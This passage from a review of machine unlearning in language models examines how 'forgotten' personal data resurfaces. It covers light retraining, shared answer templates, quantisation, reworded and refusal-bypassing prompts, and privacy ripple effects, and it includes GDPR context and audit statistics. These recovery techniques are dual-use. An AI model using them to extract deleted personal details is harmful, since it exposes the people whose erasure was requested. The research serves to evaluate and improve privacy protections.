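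Some of that rise may have come from restoring the model's fluency. Hu and colleagues print an example in which the unlearned model's answer is a string of broken words, which would score badly regardless of what information the model retained. Training on any fluent text might therefore have raised the score a little.

Their tests with exact targets avoid this problem. They made a small model unlearn questions about invented authors, then retrained it on questions that mentioned one of an author's books and checked whether it could name another. After light unlearning, it did so more than 70 per cent of the time. The titles were invented, so the model is unlikely to have guessed them. Heavier unlearning made the titles harder to recover, so its strength matters as well as the method.

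Anyone with a copy of the weights can train the model further, and customers of a company that offers fine-tuning sometimes can too. Hu and colleagues note that a company could still block the recovered content by filtering prompts. Such filtering doesn't protect someone whose phone number is in a model with public weights.

### Why the wording matters

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the form of the sentences mattered more to these results than their subject, even though the obvious explanation is that text about a subject helps the model recall other facts about it.

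Yoon and colleagues used TOFU, which covers 200 invented authors. They had the model unlearn the answers to questions that gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the author's full name. They then retrained it either on other questions about the same authors or on questions in the same format that asked for different authors' full names.

The second set brought back more of the target names under all three unlearning methods. At one stage of gradient ascent, it restored names after a few updates, while the questions about the same authors restored none. This is surprising because those questions contained the names the model was supposed to have forgotten.

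To explain this, Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into its template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. They compared the two with

loss ratio = average loss on the template / average loss on the name

A high ratio means unlearning has suppressed the template more than the name. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning. All the target answers shared similar templates, so every example suppressed the same phrases, while each name appeared in only a few examples. When the model was later trained on the template with other authors, it could begin the answer again and then produce the name.

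A forget set of contact pages might have the same weakness. Hundreds of phone numbers could follow nearly identical words, and unlearning might mostly teach the model not to continue those words. If a company later fine-tuned the model on an unrelated customer directory, it could unintentionally restore access to the old numbers. Yoon and colleagues tested names, not phone numbers, but the method would treat both as tokens that follow a shared template.

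To fix this, they reworded each question in several ways before unlearning it. The loss ratio then approached 1, and the names didn't return in their test after 50 steps of unlearning. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, with a ROUGE-L score on the retained authors of 0.41 instead of 0.10. Even 0.41 is low, so the model had still lost much of what it should have kept, which may be part of why the names stayed hidden.

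Yoon and colleagues also re-examined an earlier benchmark, BLUR, in which closely related text had restored the most knowledge. Its sets of retraining text differed in size, so the model received more updates from some than from others. When the researchers equalised the number of updates and took the best score for each set, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the benchmark's Harry Potter test, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much knowledge as text about the books.

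That result means that a company can't prevent recovery just by refusing training data that mentions the deleted person. Subject matter still makes a difference, though. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with first names, retraining on women's names restored the pair 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for retraining on gibberish.

### Reversible forgetting and the need for a control

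Xu and colleagues classify unlearning by whether it damages other knowledge and whether brief retraining undoes it. Unlearning succeeds if it is irreversible and leaves other knowledge intact. They tested six methods on Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, using scientific abstracts and computer code, and found that brief retraining could usually undo a single round of unlearning.

The original model scored 78.9 per cent on the forget set. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changes to retained output lowered this to between 66 and 71 per cent, depending on the learning rate, and one pass of retraining returned it to about 77 per cent. Training on random labels lowered the score only to between 74 and 78 per cent, so retraining had little forgetting to reverse, and the score ended at a similar level.

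This test retrained the model on the forget set itself, which would teach something even to a model that had never seen the material. Xu and colleagues describe this as the worst case. When they used retained or unrelated text instead, performance recovered more slowly.

In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) include the missing control. They made models unlearn 400 TOFU questions, retrained them on 40 of those questions, and gave the same retraining to a control model that had never seen any of the 400. The average probability of the correct answers in the forget set rose by 0.05 in the control, which is the gain from retraining on those 40 questions alone. It rose by 0.47 after unlearning with NPO and by 0.67 after RMU, so most of the recovered knowledge must have remained in the weights.

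With SHRED, the method the paper introduces, the rise was 0.15. SHRED selects the half of the tokens in each text to which the original model gave the lowest probabilities. These tend to be names, dates and other specific details, and SHRED trains the model to avoid the memorised token at those positions. To preserve the template, it trains the model to keep its original predictions everywhere else. The small rise suggests that SHRED removed or buried far more than the other methods, though 0.15 is still three times the rise in the control.

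When Xu and colleagues unlearned one set of data after another, as repeated deletion requests can require, some models lost both the targeted knowledge and the knowledge they were meant to keep. In many cases, retraining restored both, so even a model that seems ruined may still contain the information. With more aggressive settings, the damage was permanent. In one case, they could not reverse the forgetting even though it did little other damage, but they call it only "seemingly irreversible" because a different recovery attempt might succeed.

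### Storing the weights at lower precision

Companies often quantise a model before release, rounding its weights to fewer possible values so that it needs less memory. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhang et al. as evidence that this can restore unlearned knowledge. Quantising involves no new training, so the restored knowledge must already have been in the weights.

Rounding a model's weights can undo small changes made by unlearning. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1, and 4-bit storage allows 16 evenly spaced values, about 0.13 apart. If unlearning moved each weight by 0.001, fewer than 1 per cent of the weights would round to a different value than they would have without unlearning. With 8-bit storage, which allows 256 values, about 13 per cent would differ.

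The few weights that do change move by a whole step, so the rounded model isn't an exact copy of the original. Still, the example suggests that protecting other knowledge conflicts with making unlearning survive rounding, because developers protect that knowledge by keeping changes to the weights small, and small changes are the easiest to round away.

A test that recovers nothing doesn't show that the content was removed. Xu and colleagues found that quantisation and specially written prompts recovered nothing from models that had lost both the knowledge targeted for removal and the knowledge they were meant to keep, yet retraining could still restore both. Some methods may also withstand quantisation without having removed anything.

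### Recovery figures from late 2026

*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) includes one of the most recent comparisons. Its method, HGU, looks for statements that trusted sources don't support and identifies the internal units that contribute most to them. It then trains gates to reduce the activity of each of these units, about 1 per cent of each layer, without changing the original weights.

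The comparison between HGU and three other methods used reworded questions, questioning over several turns of conversation, prompts designed to get around a refusal, and more random word choice by the model. The table gives each method's worst result as a percentage, and lower figures mean less recovery.

| Method | Reworded questions | Several turns | Prompts to bypass refusal | More random output |
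|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with a penalty for other changes | 39.6 | 45.2 | 53.6 | 47.1 |
| LUNAR, which redirects internal activity | 33.7 | 39.4 | 46.8 | 41.0 |
| RapidUn, which reweights training examples | 30.1 | 34.8 | 42.2 | 37.3 |
| HGU | 27.8 | 31.8 | 38.4 | 33.5 |

No method brought recovery close to zero, and the ranking was the same in every column. But the table has no score for a model that never learned the material, so it isn't clear how much of each figure comes from guessing. The general ability scores listed here match those in the paper's tests of hazardous knowledge, which use multiple-choice questions. If the recovery tests used the same format, guessing could account for about 25 points. The figures probably don't measure recall of personal details, which would be much harder to guess.

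Zhang and colleagues compared only HGU and NPO under retraining. With up to 50 examples, the NPO model regained 90 per cent of the original performance in 290 steps and the HGU model did so in 820, so HGU slowed recovery but didn't prevent it.

HGU also withstood quantisation. Rounding the edited model's weights to 4 bits raised its accuracy on hazardous questions only from 24.4 to 26.8 per cent, compared with 52.6 per cent before unlearning. This is probably because a gate can switch a unit mostly off, which is a much larger change than the weight adjustments that rounding can erase.

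HGU leaves the information in the model by design. When Zhang and colleagues restored the gated units' original activity, 62.8 per cent of the targeted behaviour returned, compared with 8.7 per cent when they did the same with an equal number of other units. This may be adequate for a company that keeps the model on its own servers, but it offers less protection if the company publishes the model, because anyone could remove the gates.

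It is also poorly suited to finding private details on its own, because a correct phone number counts as supported if a web page confirms it. Zhang and colleagues accept that someone has to specify accurate content for it to be removed.

### Hubble's unlearning test

In the Hubble test mentioned earlier, no method cleanly removed half of the texts with 256 copies while keeping the other half. Wei and colleagues chose biographies and passages from little-known books, which the model had learned in pretraining.

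Besides RMU, they tested representation rerouting, a related method, and SatImp, which gives different weights to different tokens in the forget loss. They tried many settings of each. All three methods could weaken the model's memory of the targets, but also weakened its memory of the texts it was supposed to keep. SatImp came closest to weakening only the targets.

Wei and colleagues first used Wikipedia articles as the retain set, then the texts they wanted to keep. The second choice should have made those texts easier to protect, but the overall pattern was the same and two of the methods did worse. They conclude that current methods erase knowledge of a whole kind of text instead of the selected examples. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding about templates. The biographies to be removed had the same sentence structure as those to be kept, so a method that suppresses that structure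 would affect both.

Hu, Rostami and colleagues later tested more methods on the Hubble biographies. They gave each model the beginning of a biography and used ROUGE-L to measure how much its continuation overlapped with the real one.

| Model | Overlap with the real text |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.99 |
| NPO | 0.96 |
| RMU | 0.85 |
| SimNPO | 0.84 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.39 |
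| SHRED | 0.11 |
| Never trained on the biographies | 0.12 |

Four of the older methods failed even to suppress the text, most of which could still be recovered with an ordinary prompt. SHRED matched the model that had never seen the biographies. That is a substantial improvement, but it doesn't overturn Wei and colleagues' result, because Hu, Rostami and colleagues checked for damage with MMLU, a general exam on academic subjects. A model could lose every similar biography and still do well on it.

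### Is residual recall greatest for rare items?

If rarity caused residual recall, the model should retain little of what it knew about frequent items after unlearning, and more of what it knew about rare ones. If suppression alone caused it, some recall could remain for items of any frequency.

The comparison has to include recall before unlearning. In the earlier illustration of a million personal details whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, about 9,200 were recoverable, and 830 of those occurred only once. If unlearning left 88 per cent of the recoverable details still recoverable, regardless of frequency, about 8,100 would remain, including 730 that occurred once. An auditor who tested only after unlearning might attribute the survival of those 730 to their rarity, even though rarity had made no difference.

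Two sets of results contradict the prediction that little recall should remain for frequent items. No method cleanly removed the Hubble texts with 256 copies, which were far from rare. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge of major historical events' dates, which must also appear in a great many documents. These results show that content doesn't have to be rare to remain recallable, but neither experiment included rare items for comparison, so rarity may still have an effect.

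Deeb and Roger tested one kind of detail that resembles a private fact, the birth years of invented people, which the model had learned only through fine-tuning. They suggest that knowledge from fine-tuning is harder to recover after unlearning than knowledge from pretraining. If so, the invented birth years were removed more thoroughly than the famous dates, the opposite of what the rarity explanation predicts. But the model also learned the two kinds of fact at different stages of training, which could explain the whole difference.

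Hu and colleagues' experiment with first names is the only recovery test here that varied repetition directly. They changed how many times the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared in the training lists, unlearned it, and retrained the model on text that ended with "Anthony". After the longest retraining, the model produced the pair for 100 per cent of the prompts when it had appeared seven times, 97 per cent when it had appeared five times, 23 per cent when it had appeared three times and 0 per cent when it had appeared once. The pair was easier to recover when it had appeared more often, in line with Krishnan and colleagues' finding that frequent facts survived better in biographies.

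The zero for a single appearance doesn't establish that unlearning fully removed the pair. The test prompts were newly shuffled lists of names, so the model had to have learned that "Mark" follows "Anthony" in general, not just in one memorised list. It may never have learned that from a single example, in which case there was nothing to remove. Hu and colleagues confirmed that the unlearned models started at 0 per cent, but they don't report how often the original models produced the pair at each level of repetition.

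The other recovery results can't test the prediction. TOFU includes each question equally often, and the comparisons by Xu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues don't separate rare from frequent content. These results show that suppressed knowledge can return, but not whether its frequency affects how readily it returns.

Some earlier results do fit the rarity explanation, such as the fine-tuned LLaMA model that kept more of its rare facts than its popular ones. Suppression and rarity could both play a part. Suppression may explain why content remains at all, while frequency may affect how much remains. A phone number that appeared on one page could then be easier or harder to recover than one that appeared in 500 emails. None of these experiments followed a real detail of that kind from a single appearance in pretraining through unlearning to attempted recovery.

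## Can every rare detail be found, removed and checked?

The long tail could leave personal details in a model even if each one were easy to unlearn. A company can make its model unlearn a phone number only if it knows the number is in the training data, and a web-scale corpus contains far more rare details than anyone can list. This version of the long-tail hypothesis requires only that rare details be numerous and hard to find.

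### What the law requires

*Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a company to erase a person's data "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists these grounds, which include unlawful processing and the withdrawal of consent when the company has no other legal basis. The right has exceptions, for example when another law requires the company to keep the data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that it is still unsettled how the right applies to a trained model.

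The European Data Protection Board brings together Europe's privacy regulators. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data, or of obtaining them through ordinary queries, is insignificant. National regulators judge each case, considering every method someone is reasonably likely to use.

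In its consultation draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts that companies can't easily delete personal data from a model after training. If a company has unintentionally collected sensitive data, such as health information, the board recommends deleting it from the dataset and filtering the model's output. It treats unlearning as a longer-term option that might replace filters or retraining if it could guarantee deletion.

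Many organisations find even ordinary deletion difficult. In February 2026, after a review of 764 organisations, the EDPB reported that some used ineffective anonymisation instead of deletion and some struggled to remove data from back-ups.

### Finding one person's details

Suppose a pharmacist called Anna Müller asks a company to remove her mobile number from its model. The company has to search its training data for the number with and without the country code, and with the spaces in different places. If she also asks it to remove mentions of a past illness, the search becomes much harder, because web pages can describe an illness in many ways. She may appear as "Mueller", "A. Müller" or under a former surname, or only as "the owner of the pharmacy on Park Street". Many of the results will be about other people with the same name.

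A company can usually find everything in a customer's account because it stores the data by user. Bogen and colleagues note that training text is not organised this way. Errors in string matching and entity linking therefore affect deletion as well as counting. If a search misses a page, the detail stays in the data, and if it returns a namesake's page, the company deletes text about the wrong person.

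Müller may have to do part of the search herself. The EDPB explains that if a company's processing doesn't require it to identify people, it need not collect extra information to identify them. It then has to act on an erasure request only if the person supplies enough information to be identified. To get her number removed, Müller might have to send the company the number, her former names and the addresses of any pages she knows about, and she is unlikely to know about every copy.

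Rarity makes the search easier in one respect, because there are fewer pages to find. If a program has a 95 per cent chance of finding each relevant page, and its errors are independent, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding the only page containing a rare detail but a 36 per cent chance of finding all 20 pages containing a more common one.

The effect of missing a page also depends on how many pages contain the number. If the company misses the only page and retrains, it has removed nothing. If it misses one page of 20, the retrained model sees the number once instead of 20 times and will probably not learn it, judging by the earlier experiments on repetition. A missed page matters more in unlearning without retraining, because the model has already learned from all 20 pages. If the missed page words the fact differently, a prompt with that wording may still produce the answer.

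The company must also decide how much of each page to remove. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a request to delete someone's photographs, which could cover only portraits, or also family pictures, or even pictures with the person in the background. If Müller's number is on a staff page with nine colleagues' numbers, the company could cut only her line before retraining. Unlearning is less precise, and details that share a paragraph with material the model should keep are especially hard to remove separately.

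### Where the forget set ends

Once the company has found the pages, it has to turn them into a forget set and a retain set. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied how the boundary between the two affects unlearning. They built a benchmark, SUITE, around four topics of 25 facts each. One topic is the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a US space shuttle broke apart after launch.

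They asked about each fact in three ways. A direct question names the disaster and asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question gives the 73 seconds and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question replaces the shuttle's name with "the disaster of January 1986". Each question had 15 wordings, and a fact counted as forgotten only if none of them revealed it. For Müller's number, the three forms would be a request for her number, a question about whose number it is, and a request for the number of the pharmacy's owner.

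SUITE also tests knowledge close to the boundary of what should be removed. It asks about the shuttle's earlier flights, includes questions with the same form as the targeted ones but different subjects, and uses "Challenger" in other senses, such as the undersea Challenger Deep.

Peleg and colleagues first ran the unlearning methods on a narrow forget set containing only direct questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B. The first four columns give the percentage of targeted facts that the model still revealed. The last column gives its accuracy on other facts about the shuttle, which it should have kept.

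| Model | Direct questions | Direct or indirect | Reverse questions | Any question | Other facts about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 44 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 | 16 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 0 |

An auditor who asked only direct questions would have concluded that RMU had worked, although the model still revealed every fact in answer to at least one question. RMU had also erased the model's knowledge of the shuttle's other flights, which it should have left intact.

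Most methods worked better when the boundary between what to forget and what to retain was better defined. Peleg and colleagues added reverse questions to the forget set and near-boundary questions to the retain set. The share of facts revealed by at least one question fell from 96 to 12 per cent for NPO and from 16 to 4 per cent for gradient difference, but stayed at 100 per cent for RMU. Their own method, JensUn++, trains the model to refuse targeted questions and to answer all others as before. With it, no question revealed a fact, not even the indirect questions, which were not in the forget set.

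The scores before the improvement may overstate what the models remembered. There were only a few space shuttles, so a model could guess the answer to some reverse questions, and it had 15 attempts at each. Because the facts came from pretraining, Peleg and colleagues had no comparable model that had never seen them, which they would have needed to measure how often guessing succeeds. The topics are also famous, so someone writing questions about the Challenger disaster can look up closely related facts, whereas a company that receives Müller's request has no similar record of her life to consult.

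### What survives a complete search

A detail can survive even if the company perfectly removes everything in the forget set. The simplest case is a copy that the company left out of the set. If a business directory lists Müller's mobile number under the pharmacy's name, and the company removed only pages that name her, a model retrained on the rest can still learn the number.

Bogen and colleagues add that a model may generate a phone number even after the company has removed every page that contains it, because the model has learned from other examples what phone numbers look like. This matters little if the digits are random, but if Müller's number differs from her colleagues' only in the last two digits, a guess has a one in a hundred chance of being right.

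The model may also infer something it never read. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who gives a model a person's address and demographic details, then asks about that person's health. The model can combine the prompt with what it learned from similar people's data to reveal, or correctly guess, the person's condition. This could happen to Müller even if the training data contained no page about her. Unlearning would still have succeeded by the formal definition, because a model retrained without her data would give the same answer.

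For this reason, Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing data from a model and suppressing the model's output. A filter can block Müller's number wherever the model got it from, but the company may have to keep the number so that the filter can recognise it. The law may sometimes accept suppression. In a 2019 case, the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results from users in member states, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

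### Knock-on effects of removal

Removing some people's data can make other people's easier to detect. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found this in classifiers trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. They used membership inference to identify the 5,000 images whose presence in the training data was easiest to detect, then deleted them and retrained from scratch.

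The researchers set the attack to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 images from outside the training data. Before the deletion, it detected 1.5 per cent of all the training images, but only 0.1 per cent of the 45,000 that would be kept. Deleting the most exposed images should therefore have cut the detection rate fifteenfold. After retraining, the rate was 0.6 per cent, because some images that had been hard to detect had become easy to detect. The name "onion effect" refers to this new layer of exposed examples.

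Deleting 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain the result. Carlini and colleagues argue that an unusual image can blend in with a few similar ones and stands out once they are gone. For each of ten images that had become much more exposed, deleting just 25 influential images produced more than half of the increase. Someone who controlled enough similar examples could therefore expose a chosen person by requesting that those examples be deleted.

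Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, observed a similar effect with rare details in a language model. They took email addresses from the Enron collection, inserted each one once into Wikipedia text, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They gave the model 25,000 prompts, deleted from the data every address it produced, and fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL on what was left. The new model produced addresses that the previous one had not. After four rounds of deletion, the same prompts produced no more addresses.

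Random variation between training runs doesn't explain why deleting some addresses exposes others. Borkar and colleagues also trained five models without deleting anything, and extracted fewer distinct addresses from them than from the models trained after a deletion. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. The newly exposed addresses already had unusually high probabilities in the first model, so they had probably been close to extractable from the start.

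Adding addresses had a larger effect. When Borkar and colleagues doubled the number of addresses in the data, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283. Some of the newly extracted addresses had been in the data from the start. In the most extreme case, adding the rest of the collection let them extract over seven times as many of the addresses that were already there. Removing many people's addresses should therefore reduce exposure overall, even if it exposes a few people who were previously safe. This is consistent with the four rounds of deletion, which ended with no extractions.

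Further training can also expose an address that a model has already seen but couldn't produce. Borkar and colleagues found 177 such cases and traced them to later text with similar names. When they removed that text and repeated the training, only 10 of the 177 addresses could still be extracted. The overlap in names is probably only part of the reason, because in a separate test with four addresses, replacing the later text with other text from the same dataset prevented extraction about two-thirds of the time.

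Carlini and colleagues removed data by retraining from scratch, and Borkar and colleagues did so by repeating the fine-tuning. Neither group tested the faster unlearning methods that adjust an existing model. Those methods might expose fewer new details because they change the model less, or they might expose more because they disturb related material. Either way, a company that tested Müller's number last year and found nothing can't assume the result still holds after it has processed other people's requests.

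### How much an audit can establish

Testing for one known number is manageable. With SUITE's three question forms and 15 wordings, an auditor would ask about Müller's number 45 times, and could repeat each question to catch answers the model gives only occasionally. The long tail becomes a problem when a company wants to show that its model doesn't reveal the details of people who have never complained.

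Suppose the training data contain 500,000 rare details, and an auditor tests a random sample of n without recovering any. If the true share of recoverable details is r, the chance of that result is (1 − r)^n. The highest value of r that would still produce it at least 5 per cent of the time is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

and this is the upper limit that the audit sets with 95 per cent confidence.

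| Details tested, none recovered | Upper limit on the recoverable share | Recoverable details that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 5,000 |
| 1,800 | 1 in 600 | 830 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 |

If 300 tests recover nothing, 5,000 people could still be exposed, and unlearning may have had no effect. In Makhlouf and colleagues' Enron tests, about one in 600 of the email addresses that occurred once could be recovered with no unlearning. At that rate, an audit of 300 addresses would find nothing 61 per cent of the time. An auditor needs about 1,800 tests with no recoveries to show that the rate is below one in 600, and about 18,000 to show that unlearning has reduced it at least tenfold.

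To rule out any remaining case, an auditor has to test nearly every detail. If exactly one of the 500,000 details is still recoverable, the auditor has to test 475,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of including it. At 45 questions per detail, that is about 21 million questions, which a large developer could probably afford.

The harder requirement is a complete list of details to sample from, because the company can list only those its search program found. If the program missed 50,000 phone numbers because they were in an unusual format, no random sample from the list will include them. Membership inference can't reliably identify the missing details, because it is barely better than random guessing for text that appeared once.

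The calculation also assumes that the test recovers every detail the model can be made to reveal. If the auditor's questions recover only half of those details, the upper limit doubles, and a clean sample of 300 is compatible with 10,000 exposed people. In the SUITE experiment, direct questions recovered 4 per cent of the facts after RMU, while other questions could recover all of them, so the true limit can be many times higher than the formula's.

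An auditor can find more leaks with the same effort by testing the details most likely to leak, such as those with many copies. But the formula applies only to random samples, so if a targeted search finds no leaks, the auditor learns little about the untested details.

### Why an average can hide the tail

Most unlearning benchmarks report an average over all the test questions. An average recall of 1 per cent on 1,000 phone numbers after unlearning could mean that the model gives each number once in every hundred answers, or that it always gives ten of the numbers and never the other 990. The average is the same in both cases, but the second is much worse for the ten people whose numbers it always gives.

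The average also depends on what the benchmark samples. In the earlier example of a million items that follow Zipf's law with s = 1, singletons are half of the items but less than 4 per cent of the mentions. Suppose unlearning failed for every singleton and succeeded for everything else. The measured failure rate would be 50 per cent if the benchmark sampled distinct items, but less than 4 per cent if it sampled passages from the training text, where frequent items appear more often.

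Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, argue that common evaluation practices obscure how models handle rare knowledge. The paper focuses mainly on models knowing too little of it, but average scores can also hide rare knowledge that a model should have unlearned.

After Peleg and colleagues used JensUn++ to unlearn all four SUITE topics in turn, Llama 3.2 3B still revealed 3 per cent of the targeted facts. All of these concerned the conservatorship of the singer Britney Spears, where the rate was 12 per cent. The model revealed none of the facts about the other three topics, which included the Challenger disaster and Steve Jobs's medical history. The conservatorship was the only topic about the private life of a living person. It was also the last one they unlearned, which may be why it differed.
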